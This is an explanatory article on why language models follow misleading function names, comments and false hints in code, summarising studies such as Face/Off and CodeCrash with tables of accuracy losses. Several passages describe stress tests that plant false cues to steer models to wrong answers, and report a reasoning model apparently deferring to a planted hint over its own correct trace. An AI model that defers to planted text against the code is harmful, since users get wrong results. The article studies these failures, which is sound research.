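# Why language models follow misleading names and comments in code

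## What a misleading cue is and which source should win

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write, explain and test computer code. Code contains ordinary English in the names programmers choose and the comments they leave for one another. This English usually describes the code correctly. When it doesn't, language models often answer questions and write tests as if it did. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the English or the code was right, which is hard to tell from the code alone.

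### Code, comments and tests

A *function* is a small piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result. Programmers choose its *name*, and the computer accepts almost any name, so a function called `is_even` can add up a shopping bill. A *comment* is a note that the computer skips. In the programming language Python, it starts with a # sign. A *docstring* is a longer description at the top of a function, which editors and documentation tools display to people using the function. It normally doesn't affect the result either. Names, comments and docstrings are all *semantic cues*, meaning text in or around code that suggests what the code does but that the computer never executes.

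A *unit test* is a short program that calls one function with a chosen input and checks the result with an *assertion*. For example, `assert compute(4) == True` raises an error unless `compute(4)` returns True. Testers call whatever determines the correct result the *test oracle*. In a unit test, the oracle is usually the expected value written after the `==`. The assertion looks the same whether that value came from a written requirement, from the programmer's own expectation, or from running the code and copying the result.

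A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. Given a *prompt* (the text a user supplies), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. So if a prompt ends in `assert compute(4) ==`, the model continues with a value it rates as likely. No code runs unless a developer has connected the model to a tool that can run programs. Python discards comments before a program starts, but a language model receives comments and code together in a single stream of tokens.

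### One function in three versions

Here is a function whose comment and code agree:

```python
# return whether n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing n by 2, and `==` checks whether two values are equal. For n = 4, the remainder is 0, so the function returns True. A reader who looked only at the comment would also expect True, since 4 is even. The name `compute` doesn't indicate what the function does, so the comment is the only cue.

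In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) built 45 sets of short Python functions. Each set has one version in which cue and code agree, one with an altered cue, and one with altered code. Each alteration took only one or two small edits. In the even/odd function, changing a word or a digit is enough to create a *semantic conflict*, in which a semantic cue implies different behaviour from the code.

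Suppose the comment now reads "return whether n is odd" and the code stays the same. For n = 4, the comment implies False, but the code still compares a remainder of 0 with 0 and returns True. If the comment instead says "even", as before, and the code ends in `== 1`, the comment implies True for n = 4, but the code compares the remainder of 0 with 1 and returns False.

| Version | Comment implies for n = 4 | Code returns for n = 4 | An answer of True is | An answer of False is |
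|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "even", code `== 0` | True | True | both | neither |
| Comment "odd", code `== 0` | False | True | execution-consistent | cue-consistent |
| Comment "even", code `== 1` | True | False | cue-consistent | execution-consistent |

The last two columns use Abdelsalam and colleagues' four labels for a model's answers. An answer is *cue-consistent* if it matches only what the cue implies, and *execution-consistent* if it matches only what the code returns. The label is *both* if the answer matches the cue and the code, and *neither* if it matches neither one.

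The label "neither" is useful because models also make ordinary mistakes. A model that gets the arithmetic wrong has failed differently from one that gives the specific wrong answer the comment implies, and counting only right and wrong answers would not distinguish the two.

When the cue and the code conflict, no answer from the even/odd function can fit both, since every whole number is either even or odd. With other functions, an answer can sometimes fit both. Suppose a function has the comment "return n doubled" but computes n times n. For n = 3, the comment implies 6 and the code returns 9, so 6 is cue-consistent, 9 is execution-consistent and 8 is neither. For n = 2, the comment and the code both give 4, so the test `assert compute(2) == 4` passes whichever the programmer meant. This is a *non-discriminating test*, meaning one whose input gives the same result under the cue and the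 code, so it cannot reveal the conflict.

### Stale comment or buggy code

The version with the comment "even" and the code `== 1` could have come about in at least two ways. The programmer may have wanted to detect even numbers and typed 1 instead of 0, in which case the comment states the intent and the code has a bug. Or the function may have used to detect even numbers until the project needed odd ones, and a colleague changed the digit but forgot the comment. Then the code is right and the comment is *stale*. Both histories leave the same text, so no reader, however capable, can tell from those three lines alone which one happened. Abdelsalam and colleagues call such conflicts inherently ambiguous and hold that neither source has authority without some outside check.

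When a comment and the code disagree in a real project, either one may be wrong. Tan's *iComment* describes a case from the Linux kernel in which the comment was right. A comment in the disk-driver code required a function's caller to hold a lock, but another function called it without one. (A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.) Tan's team reported the mismatch, and the Linux developers confirmed that the code was wrong. Across Linux and three other large code bases, the team's automatic checker found 60 mismatches, which the team sorted into 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. The split may well be different for everyday descriptions of what a function returns, because the checker looked for a narrow family of rules, chiefly about locks and function calls, where a comment tends to state a firm requirement.

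*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in an Android development tool from JetBrains. A function loaded a set of identifiers from a file, and its comment described the return value as "the list of their names". Developers then deliberately rewrote the function to return only true or false, so the code was right and the old comment had become false. They deleted the false description but didn't add one for the new return value. Two automatic comment-updating programs that Ge and colleagues tried on the same change left the false description in place.

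A comment can also be wrong from the start. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues found one in a QR code generator, where a developer had copied a comment from one calculation to another that worked differently.

Sometimes an outsider can't tell whether the code or its documentation is wrong. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) describe a function in the open-source project Hoppscotch that is documented as returning the highest index in a list plus 1, but the code returns the highest index without adding 1. Either a programmer forgot the addition or the documentation is wrong, and Xu and colleagues argue that telling which requires detailed knowledge of the project. Their tool highlights the conflicting passages, explains the mismatch and leaves the repair to a developer, because automatically rewriting the documentation would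 mean assuming that the code is right.

How a model should resolve a conflict also depends on the task. In *output prediction*, the task is to state what a piece of code returns for a given input without running it. The correct answer is whatever the code returns, so a cue-consistent answer is an error even if the comment expresses exactly what the programmer wanted.

When writing a test, however, a model has to take the expected value from the intended behaviour, because a test compares what the code does with what it should do. In the version with the comment "even" and the code `== 1`, a model might write `assert compute(4) == True`, which fails. If the `1` was a typing error, that failure exposes the bug, whereas `assert compute(4) == False` would pass and treat the bug as correct behaviour. If the comment was out of date instead, the first test's failure is a false alarm and the second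 test is correct.

Abdelsalam and colleagues measure correctness against execution in both tasks. This is plainly the right standard for output prediction. For tests, it means that the pass rates count as failures some assertions that a tester would want to keep. They acknowledge that no independent specification defines the intended behaviour of their functions, which is part of their reason for reporting the four labels alongside the pass rates. The labels are safer to rely on, because a label such as "cue-consistent" shows only which source an answer agrees with, not whether that source was the right one to follow.

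### How often comments and code drift apart

These conflicts matter because they also occur outside laboratory examples. The most direct estimate of how common they are comes from Xu and colleagues, who sampled 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively maintained open-source projects in four programming languages. A language model flagged 337 of the functions as inconsistent with their documentation, and the researchers confirmed 211 of these by hand, or 11% of the whole sample. They did not check the functions that the model hadn't flagged, so they treat 11% as a conservative lower bound. The figure depends partly on one person's judgement, because a single person labelled most of the cases, but when two people independently labelled 200 of them, their agreement was substantial.

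Some of these mismatches, such as a missing parameter (an input the function accepts) or a wrongly stated type, would not mislead a reader about what a function returns. But of the 352 separate inconsistencies the researchers confirmed, 47% were logical contradictions between the description and the code, and another 30% were features that the documentation described but the code lacked.

Comments usually become misleading because people change the code without updating them. Wen and colleagues traced the full history of 1,500 Java projects, more than three million commits, and found that only 13% to 20% of code changes came with a change to a related comment. Many of the other changes left no false comment behind because they altered nothing that a comment mentioned, so the figure measures only how often comments had a chance to become outdated. Individual cases show how long an outdated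 comment can last. In one project, a developer renamed a variable but missed a comment that mentioned it, and the comment wasn't corrected until 20 days later. In another, the developers restructured part of the program in 2012 but didn't correct its description until 2013.

Some stale comments survive far longer. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, searched the Linux kernel for comments naming functions that no longer exist. One comment dated from January 2010. Developers removed the function that April, but the comment was still there when Sun and colleagues scanned the code.

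Their tool flagged 869 of 83,241 mentions, or 1.0%. A manual check of 200 flagged mentions confirmed 178. A check of 200 that the tool had not flagged found 2 more stale ones. If that rate held across the remaining mentions, roughly 82,000, the tool would have missed about as many as it caught, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The 1% is compatible with the 11% from Xu and colleagues because Sun and colleagues count one narrow fault per mention of a function, while Xu and colleagues count any false statement in a function's whole description. A dead reference may also do little harm to somebody who only wants to know what the code returns. Neither figure covers misleading function names, which are harder to count because a name describes behavior less precisely than a sentence does.

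Coding agents, which are language models that edit a project's files and run commands on their own, now produce part of this material. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied 33,097 sets of changes that agents proposed to public projects. When a proposal had several steps and changed both code and documentation, the agent changed the code first 4.7 times as often as it changed the documentation first. The count covers documentation files but not comments inside the code, so it is only indirect evidence about comments. Gao and Chen also reviewed recordings of 557 working sessions with coding agents and found no instance of an agent explicitly using documentation as the standard for checking code.

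## Associations between names and behaviour learned in training

A language model learns to write code by predicting, token by token, code that people have written. In that code, a function called `is_even` nearly always checks whether a number is even, so using the name helps the model predict the rest of the function, and training strengthens whatever improves prediction. The first explanation for cue-consistent answers is that models learn to associate names with behaviour from many accurate examples, and keep relying on that association in the few functions where the name is wrong.

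This explanation draws on two older ideas. The *naturalness hypothesis* holds that the code people write is repetitive and predictable enough to model statistically, which is why language models work on code at all. *Shortcut learning* occurs when a model does well on standard tests by using a feature that stops being reliable once conditions change. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose experiments test the explanation most directly, give an example from natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get the answer from superficial features of the wording, and researchers needed specially built counterexamples to distinguish such models from those that had worked out how the sentences relate.

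Names are an unusual shortcut because programmers choose them to save readers time. Shen and colleagues accept that using names is normal and often helpful, but they ask whether a model gives a name the right weight when the code contradicts it.

### When it makes sense to trust the name

How much weight a reader should give a name depends on how often names are correct and how well the reader understands code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a function does one of two things, each equally likely before anyone looks. Its name indicates the right one 98% of the time. A model working only from the code gets it right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of whether the name is correct. Now suppose the name indicates one behaviour and the model's reading of the code indicates the other.

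When the name and the model's reading of the code conflict, exactly one of them must be wrong. The probability that the name is right and the reading wrong is 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196, and the probability of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. The name is therefore right in about 92% of such conflicts (0.196 / 0.212), so the model should follow it.

If the model reads code correctly 99% of the time, the odds that the name is right become 49 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.49 to 1. The name is then right in only about 33% of conflicts, so the model should follow the code. When the two are equally reliable, for example at 98% each, they are equally likely to be right in a conflict.

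Trusting a name can therefore be sensible for a weak reader of code but a mistake for a strong one, so a model should rely on names less as it gets better at reading code. How much to trust names also depends on where the code comes from. The 98% figure no longer applies if someone has warned the model that the names are scrambled.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a misleading name may itself cause the misreading, in which case the model in effect counts the name twice. Nobody has measured the 98%. For written descriptions, the 11% mismatch rate that Xu and colleagues found would put the break-even point at very roughly 89%. The calculation also covers only what the code does, not what a test should expect.

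### Renaming code without changing its behaviour

Researchers noticed early on that models rely on names. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT explained a programming exercise correctly but couldn't usefully review it after the researchers renamed everything and added dummy code. Because they made both changes at once, the case can't show how much the names mattered.

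Shen and colleagues isolate the effect of names with a framework called Face/Off, which presents each piece of code in four versions. The *original* version has the programmer's names. The *perturbative* version replaces them with similar ones, and the *anonymous* version uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. The *confusing* version takes its names from an unrelated function, so a function that computes a mean absolute deviation might be called `even_odd_count`. The team renamed only things defined inside the code, because renaming an outside function would change what the code calls. They also checked that the rest of the program stayed the same.

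The team tested models on four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a description. In summarising, it describes the code in one sentence. In completion, it finishes a partly written function, which the team then runs against tests. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did every task except search. For search, the team used an OpenAI text encoder and two small code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

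| Task and model | Original | Perturbative | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search, GraphCodeBERT (rank score) | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Summarising, GPT-4o-mini (word overlap) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini (% passing tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The rank score is 100 if the right piece of code always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Confusing names gave the lowest score for every model on every task. In completion, they cut the pass rate by 17% to 34% of its original value. Placeholders lowered the pass rate much less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them than with the original names (89.4% against 86.2%).

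The summarising scores are the weakest part of this evidence. They measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written description, and a model can produce many of those words without working out what the program does. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of the code, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, compared with 18.8 for intact code.

A lower score also doesn't show whether the model lost a helpful cue or the wrong name led it towards a wrong answer. To distinguish between these, Shen and colleagues showed each model the code with two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's, and asked it to choose.

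| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With placeholders for names, the last three models chose the right description about 99% of the time, so the remaining code was enough to identify it. The same models chose the donor's description in 21% to 27% of cases when the code used the donor's names, so the names led them to a particular wrong answer.

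In one completion test, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function for mean absolute deviation, including the line that calculates the mean. With the original names or placeholders, it finished the function correctly. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, it counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, despite that line. Function names seem to matter most. Changing only the function name harmed code summaries more than changing only a parameter or variable name, even though the function's name appears only about once in a typical sample.

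### Attempts to remove the effect, and a case where it nearly vanishes

Shen and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' reliance on misleading names by changing the prompt. They added examples of renamed code with correct answers, or told the model that the names might have been altered and that it should replace them with placeholders before answering. Some scores on confusingly named code improved, but none of these prompts raised them to the level of scores on the original code.

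For three small models, the team changed the training data instead. CodeT5 had learned to summarise from ordinary code and scored 22.6 on original names and 11.7 on confusing ones. After training on code with placeholders, it scored 20.9 and 15.0. The other two models changed in the same way. This is the closest the study comes to testing the training explanation. When names carried less information in the training data, the models depended on them less but scored lower on ordinary code. Some dependence remained, which is unsurprising, since all three models had already seen large amounts of normally named code. The scores again measure word overlap, so the sizes of these changes deserve little weight. Shen and colleagues call learned associations a plausible contributor and say their experiments don't identify the cause.

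The effect almost disappeared in a fifth experiment. The team picked 317 variables whose type (such as text, whole number or list) could be inferred from nearby code, and asked three models to name the type. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder, or with a name that suggested a conflicting type, changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did better with a conflicting name than with a placeholder.

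Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when nearby code gives the answer without them. That fits the break-even calculation, because a model should need the name least where it reads the code most reliably. But this experiment changed only one variable's name, while the main tasks replaced all the local names. Some of the difference may arise because one wrong name affects the model less than a whole set does.

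### Newer models

All the models in Face/Off date from 2024 or earlier, and results on newer ones are less uniform. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and three larger open models (Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). Removing informative names made summaries of ordinary classes (bundles of related functions) worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 87 to 59, and in one case it described a Minesweeper game's grid updates line by line instead of recognising the game. Its score fell only from 73 to 70 on solutions to programming-contest problems, which mostly use one- or two-letter names and so had few informative names to remove.

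Results differed for output prediction, where Le, Pham and colleagues replaced the original names with plain placeholders such as `var1`, near-identical strings of similar-looking characters, medical terms, or names that described the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The look-alike strings did more harm than the misleading names in six of the eight comparisons (four models on two sets of programs), although misleading names should have done the most harm if models simply relied on the meaning of names. On the contest programs, GPT-4o scored 82.9% with the original names, 82.3% with misleading ones and 68.7% with look-alikes. Scores with misleading names were higher than with plain placeholders in four comparisons and lower in the other four.

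The look-alike strings probably hurt performance because they are hard to tell apart, so a model tracing the code may confuse one variable with another. Names with false meanings did no more harm than names with no meaning. The prompt required the models to work through the program step by step, which may have reduced the influence of the names. The samples were small, at 37 and 96 programs. Le, Pham and colleagues also found signs that familiar names help some models recall memorised answers. Renaming would then hurt performance even in a model that did not rely on what the names mean.

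In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested a later generation of models on short Python functions, replacing the names with common ones drawn at random from other projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2 started at the same level and fell to 75.8%. Most of GPT-5.2's drop probably has a more general cause than the names, because its accuracy also fell to about 76% when the team kept the names and rearranged the code, and again when they used the original code with a reworded prompt. Random names also don't point to a specific wrong answer, so the experiment is a weaker test of misdirection than Face/Off's choice between two descriptions.

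Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected deliberately misleading names in every test on readable code, for instance by noticing the sign of a force in a physics simulation. These were single runs on code he had designed himself. *NameTrap* (2026) found that deliberately misleading names affected six coding agents more than random or neutral names did, so the meaning of names still influences recent systems in at least some settings.

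### People reading the same code

Misleading names can lead people to make mistakes too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions with pencil and paper. The students got 40.5% right on the baseline version, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones.

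That small average loss combines two large changes. With misleading names, accuracy fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 50% in Python. Each of these figures is based on only 60 to 70 answers, and Nguyen and colleagues say more testing is needed to confirm which gaps are real. The baseline also lacked the names most likely to help students, because every function in it had the neutral name `myFunct`. The response times are more suggestive. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, as one would expect if the successful students had ignored the names and traced the code.

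Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same problems to seven small models. Five of them got less than a quarter right on every version, so an effect would be hard to see in their scores. Uninformative names barely changed the scores of the two best models, but misleading names lowered them by more than 10 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.8% at baseline, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. This matches the result of Face/Off's choice test. Unlike the students, these two models did worse with misleading names in both languages.

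The most experienced students scored 40% on the baseline and 56% with misleading names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen call these students experts and take the improvement as a sign that experts reason from structure. But they were still undergraduates, and a subgroup of 50 people answering 12 questions each is too small to establish that misleading names help anyone.

The same team checked whether misleading names make models more confident in wrong answers. They tested nine small models on a second set of 50 problems and measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens it wrote. They found no general shift. Compared with uninformative names, misleading ones lowered the models' average confidence in their wrong answers on 26 problems and raised it on 24. Confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model's uncertainty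 was also concentrated on the names. In that group, 10% of answers (only 8 of 80) were confidently wrong, compared with 5% where neither condition held. Accuracy was 21%, compared with 32%.

### Reliance or miscalibration

These studies establish that models rely on names and that wrong names can steer them to specific wrong answers. It is harder to establish whether models rely on names too much. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that models also register what the code does, which would mean they have more than names to rely on. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect what job a variable does, such as accumulating a total or keeping the largest value so far. Given one variable that did the job and one that apparently didn't, the probes ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Replacing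 the variable names with neutral ones lowered that figure by less than 2 percentage points.

Vasson and colleagues tested five models and found that information about behaviour remained when the variable's name was removed. However, they left other names and comments in place and didn't test misleading names. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses in its answer.

Face/Off's choice test gives a rough figure for the break-even calculation. Three models identified the right description about 99% of the time with placeholders, so if they treated names as 98% reliable, they should have followed the code rather than the names. But the confusing version replaces every local name with names from one donor, and in real projects a complete and consistent set of wrong names must be far rarer than a single wrong one. If it happened in one function in a thousand, the odds would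 favour the names by about 10 to 1, even for a model that reads code correctly 99% of the time. The models may therefore have weighted names sensibly for ordinary code and failed only because the test code was unusual.

Warning a model that names may be false makes a better test, because the usual reliability of names no longer justifies trusting them. Shen and colleagues' warnings helped only partly, which suggests that those older models did overweight names. Guzmán Lorenzo found something similar in Claude Opus 4.6 when he asked it to restore two programs he had scrambled. It kept the wrong names in all 12 runs across four versions of the prompt, three of which told it to verify the names. In most of the runs he checked on one of the programs, it correctly described the operation in a comment beside the wrong name. The model may have interpreted the task as restoring somebody else's code,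 in which case keeping a recovered name is defensible. When he asked for a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names remained in one run out of five on one program and in none on the other.

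## Written hints in place of working through the code

A function's name suggests what kind of job it does, but a comment can state the result. The second proposed explanation for cue-consistent answers is that models use such comments to avoid tracing the program, which means following it line by line with a particular input. Tracing can take many steps, each depending on the one before, while copying a value from a comment takes one step.

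One of the problems that Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, gave to language models uses a function equivalent to this one and asks what it returns for the text `'0011'`:

```python
def minimumCost(text):
    cost = 0
    for k in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[k] != text[k - 1]:
            cost = cost + min(k, len(text) - k)
    return cost
```

Given `'0011'`, the function compares each character with the one before it. The first pair, 0 and 0, match, so it adds nothing. The second pair, 0 and 1, differ, so it adds the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2, which is 2. The third pair match, and the function returns 2. Suppose a comment above the function listed the result for this input as 1. That would be believable, since the text switches from 0 to 1 once. A reader who accepted the comment could answer immediately, but the answer would be wrong.

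Models have an extra reason to rely on names and comments instead of tracing the code when they must answer immediately. A model passes the prompt through a fixed number of layers before it produces the first token of its answer, so it must complete the whole trace within those layers, whether the loop runs three times or thirty. A *chain of thought*, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, eases this limit because the model can write down the running total after each round and read it back.

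If models follow hints instead of tracing the code, false hints should cause more errors on programs that take longer to trace, and fewer when the model writes out its steps. Lam's team collected results relevant to both predictions.

### How the team altered the programs

Lam and colleagues took 1,279 questions from two existing collections: 800 short Python functions from CRUXEval and 479 coding-contest programs from LiveCodeBench. The main task was output prediction. They tested 17 ordinary language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They also tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are *reasoning models*, trained to write long reasoning before every answer. All 20 models came out in 2024 or early 2025.

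The team changed each program in several ways that did not affect its return value, and checked the altered programs by running them. Some changes affected only the structure. The team replaced function and variable names with placeholders such as `f` and `Var_1`, rewrote conditions in roundabout ways (`not not x` instead of `x`), and added useless code, such as loops that never run and functions that are never called. One version combined all three changes.

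Other changes added false statements in English. GPT-4o drafted general-purpose misleading comments, for example that a variable is set up but never filled, and the researchers picked which ones to use. They placed these comments beside function definitions, loops, conditions, assignments and return statements. In another version, they put similar false claims into print statements. A print statement isn't strictly a semantic cue, because the computer executes it, but it only displays text and doesn't change the value the function returns.

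The false hints were more specific. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but incorrect hint for each problem, and the team inserted it as a comment. One program returns −1, for instance, but its hint suggested that it returns 12.

| Change to the program | Average loss when answering at once | Average loss with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| All three structural changes | 25% (14 points) | 15% (11 points) |
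| Misleading comments | 24% (13 points) | 15% (11 points) |
| Misleading print statements | 24% (13 points) | 20% (15 points) |
| Plausible false hints | 20% (11 points) | 6% (5 points) |

These are averages over the 17 ordinary models. Each percentage is a share of the score on the unaltered programs, and points are percentage points. The points in the last column are approximate because they come from multiplying each model's relative loss by its original score.

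When models answered at once, hints did the least damage on average, but they lowered scores by 7 points on CRUXEval and 18 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench programs seem to need many steps that are individually easy. GPT-4o scored 65% on them when it answered at once, below its overall 69%, but 94% with a chain of thought, above its overall 92%. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern. A hint saves the most work on this kind of program, so the larger drop supports the first prediction. An alternative explanation is that LiveCodeBench programs have meaningful names, such as `minimumCost`, and a false hint may be more convincing when it fits the name.

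Larger models in the same family usually lost less. Averaged over all the changes, Llama 3.1 lost 23% of its score at 8 billion parameters and 16% at 405 billion. This is the direction the break-even calculation predicts, since a model that reads code better needs cues less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this pattern less well. It had the best score of the 17 models on unaltered programs when answering immediately, but its skill at reading code protected it much better from vague false statements than from a specific wrong answer. It lost only 9% to misleading comments but 26% to hints.

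### Deference and distraction

A wrong answer on an altered program may match the cue, which suggests that the model *deferred* to it, or match neither the cue nor the code, which suggests that the extra text *distracted* the model. In the example above, where the comment gives the result as 1, an answer of 1 would suggest deference and an answer of 3 would suggest distraction. Deference supports the idea that models use hints in place of tracing the code, whereas distraction only shows that clutter makes tracing harder.

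Lam and colleagues make a similar distinction in their case studies. They describe a model as distracted when embedded text diverts its reasoning, and as rationalising when it adjusts its reasoning to justify a hint. They found both in one answer from Qwen2.5-72B.

The losses from misleading comments are weak evidence that models defer to them. A comment claiming that a variable never gets filled usually doesn't imply any particular return value, so there may be no answer that follows from the comment. Structural changes, which make no false claims, lowered scores slightly more than the comments did, so a model can evidently lose 13 or 14 points from confusing code alone. This also affects how to interpret the study's headline figure, an average loss of 23%, because structural changes make up half of it.

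Hints are better evidence because they add little clutter and point to a specific wrong answer, yet still lower scores by 11 points. Applying the labels that Abdelsalam and colleagues use would settle the question, because a count of cue-consistent answers would show how many failures matched the hint.

### When following a false comment does no harm

Misleading comments did not hurt performance on a second task, *input prediction*, in which the model sees a function and a desired result and has to name an input that produces it. When models answered immediately, misleading comments raised the average score by 4% and misleading print statements by 1%. With a chain of thought, each changed the score by less than 1%.

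An invented example shows how that can happen:

```python
def f(s):
    # this condition is never true
    if len(s) > 5:
        s = s[:5]
    return s
```

The comment is false, because the function cuts any text longer than five characters down to its first five. Suppose the task is to predict the output for the input `'hello world'`. A model that accepts the comment will ignore the condition and answer `'hello world'`, but the function returns `'hello'`. Now suppose the task is to find an input that produces `'hello'`. The model will again ignore the condition, conclude that the function returns its input unchanged, and answer `'hello'`. That answer is correct, though `'hello world'` would be too.

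Input prediction often has many right answers, so a model can ignore part of the program and still find one. Lam and colleagues think the false comments encouraged this by labelling parts of the code as irrelevant, which left the models with a simpler problem. They warn against taking the higher scores as evidence of better understanding. A test built on the input `'hello'` would also fail to distinguish models that understand the code from those that don't.

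Hints still lowered scores in this task, by 20% when models answered directly and by 12% when they used a chain of thought. A hint that points to a wrong input leads models away from the right answers, even if there are many.

### What a chain of thought changes

Across all the changes, a chain of thought reduced the average relative loss in output prediction from about 23% to about 14%. Part of that improvement comes from higher scores on unaltered programs, where the 17 models averaged 57% when they answered at once and 78% with a chain of thought. The same number of lost points is a smaller share of a higher score. The average loss fell only from about 13 points to about 10.

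Most of the real gain was on hints, where the loss fell from 11 points to about 5. GPT-4o's loss from hints fell from 13% of its score to 1%. This matches the second prediction. Once a model has written out the steps, it has its own result and relies less on the hint.

Chain of thought reduced the loss from misleading comments by only about 2 points and slightly increased the loss from print statements. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 32% of its score to print statements when it answered at once and 42% with a chain of thought. Lam and colleagues explain that models tend to include the print statements in their reasoning and then misinterpret them. A false remark beside a single line can introduce an error into the model's trace of the program, whereas a false hint about the final result conflicts with the trace as a whole. The team ran each chain-of-thought test only once, so the figure for any one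 model could easily move by a few points.

A model can write out the steps without checking the comments against them. In a separate test on CRUXEval, the team gradually raised the share of places in the code that had a misleading comment, from none to all, and accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-72B's chain of thought shrank slightly, from an average of 295 tokens to 275, which the team takes as a sign that the model was reaching conclusions too early. The reasoning model QwQ-32B's output grew from 1,391 tokens to 1,814 because it tried to resolve the contradictions before answering.

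### Telling a model to ignore the comments

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore comments and everything else that isn't code. Lam and colleagues tested this instruction with three models on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Answering | Unaltered program | Misleading comments | Misleading comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | At once | 67.8% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
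| DeepSeek-V3 | With a chain of thought | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | At once | 64.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | With a chain of thought | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | At once | 54.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | With a chain of thought | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered at once. It helped more when they used a chain of thought, with DeepSeek-V3 recovering over half of what it had lost, GPT-4o about a quarter and Qwen2.5-72B very little.

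False hints gave a similar result. When DeepSeek-V3 answered without a chain of thought, the hints lowered its score from 67.8% to 47.7%, and the instruction raised it to only 47.8%. With a chain of thought, the hints lowered its score by only 2 points, and the instruction raised it to 94.6%, slightly above its score on unaltered programs.

These numbers are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that a model relies on a hint because it can't trace the code in the time available. DeepSeek-V3 answered 68% of these questions correctly when it had to respond immediately and there was no false text. When there was false text and it was told to ignore it, it answered 42% or 48% correctly. So on at least a fifth of the questions, the model could get the answer from the code and had a clear reason to do so, but still failed.

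Telling a model to ignore a comment, unlike deleting it, leaves the comment in the prompt, where the model still processes it. The instruction can help only if the model's computation then reduces the comment's influence, and in these three models that happened mostly when they could write out their reasoning. Pass rates can't show what happens inside the network at that point.

### Reasoning models

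The three reasoning models did far better than the others on unaltered programs, and the structural changes hardly affected them. Their results on false text varied widely. This table gives the figures for LiveCodeBench. The team ran o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Score on unaltered programs | Points lost to comments | Points lost to print statements | Points lost to hints | Average tokens, unaltered → with hints |
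|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 12.3 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

At high effort, o3-mini answered every question correctly without hints but got more than a quarter of them wrong with hints. Distraction is an unlikely cause, because print statements full of false remarks lowered its score by less than 1 point. Deference is a better explanation, since the model could trace these programs correctly and probably discarded its own result in favour of the hint. If so, it wasn't skipping work, because it wrote more than three times as much as usual before accepting the hint.

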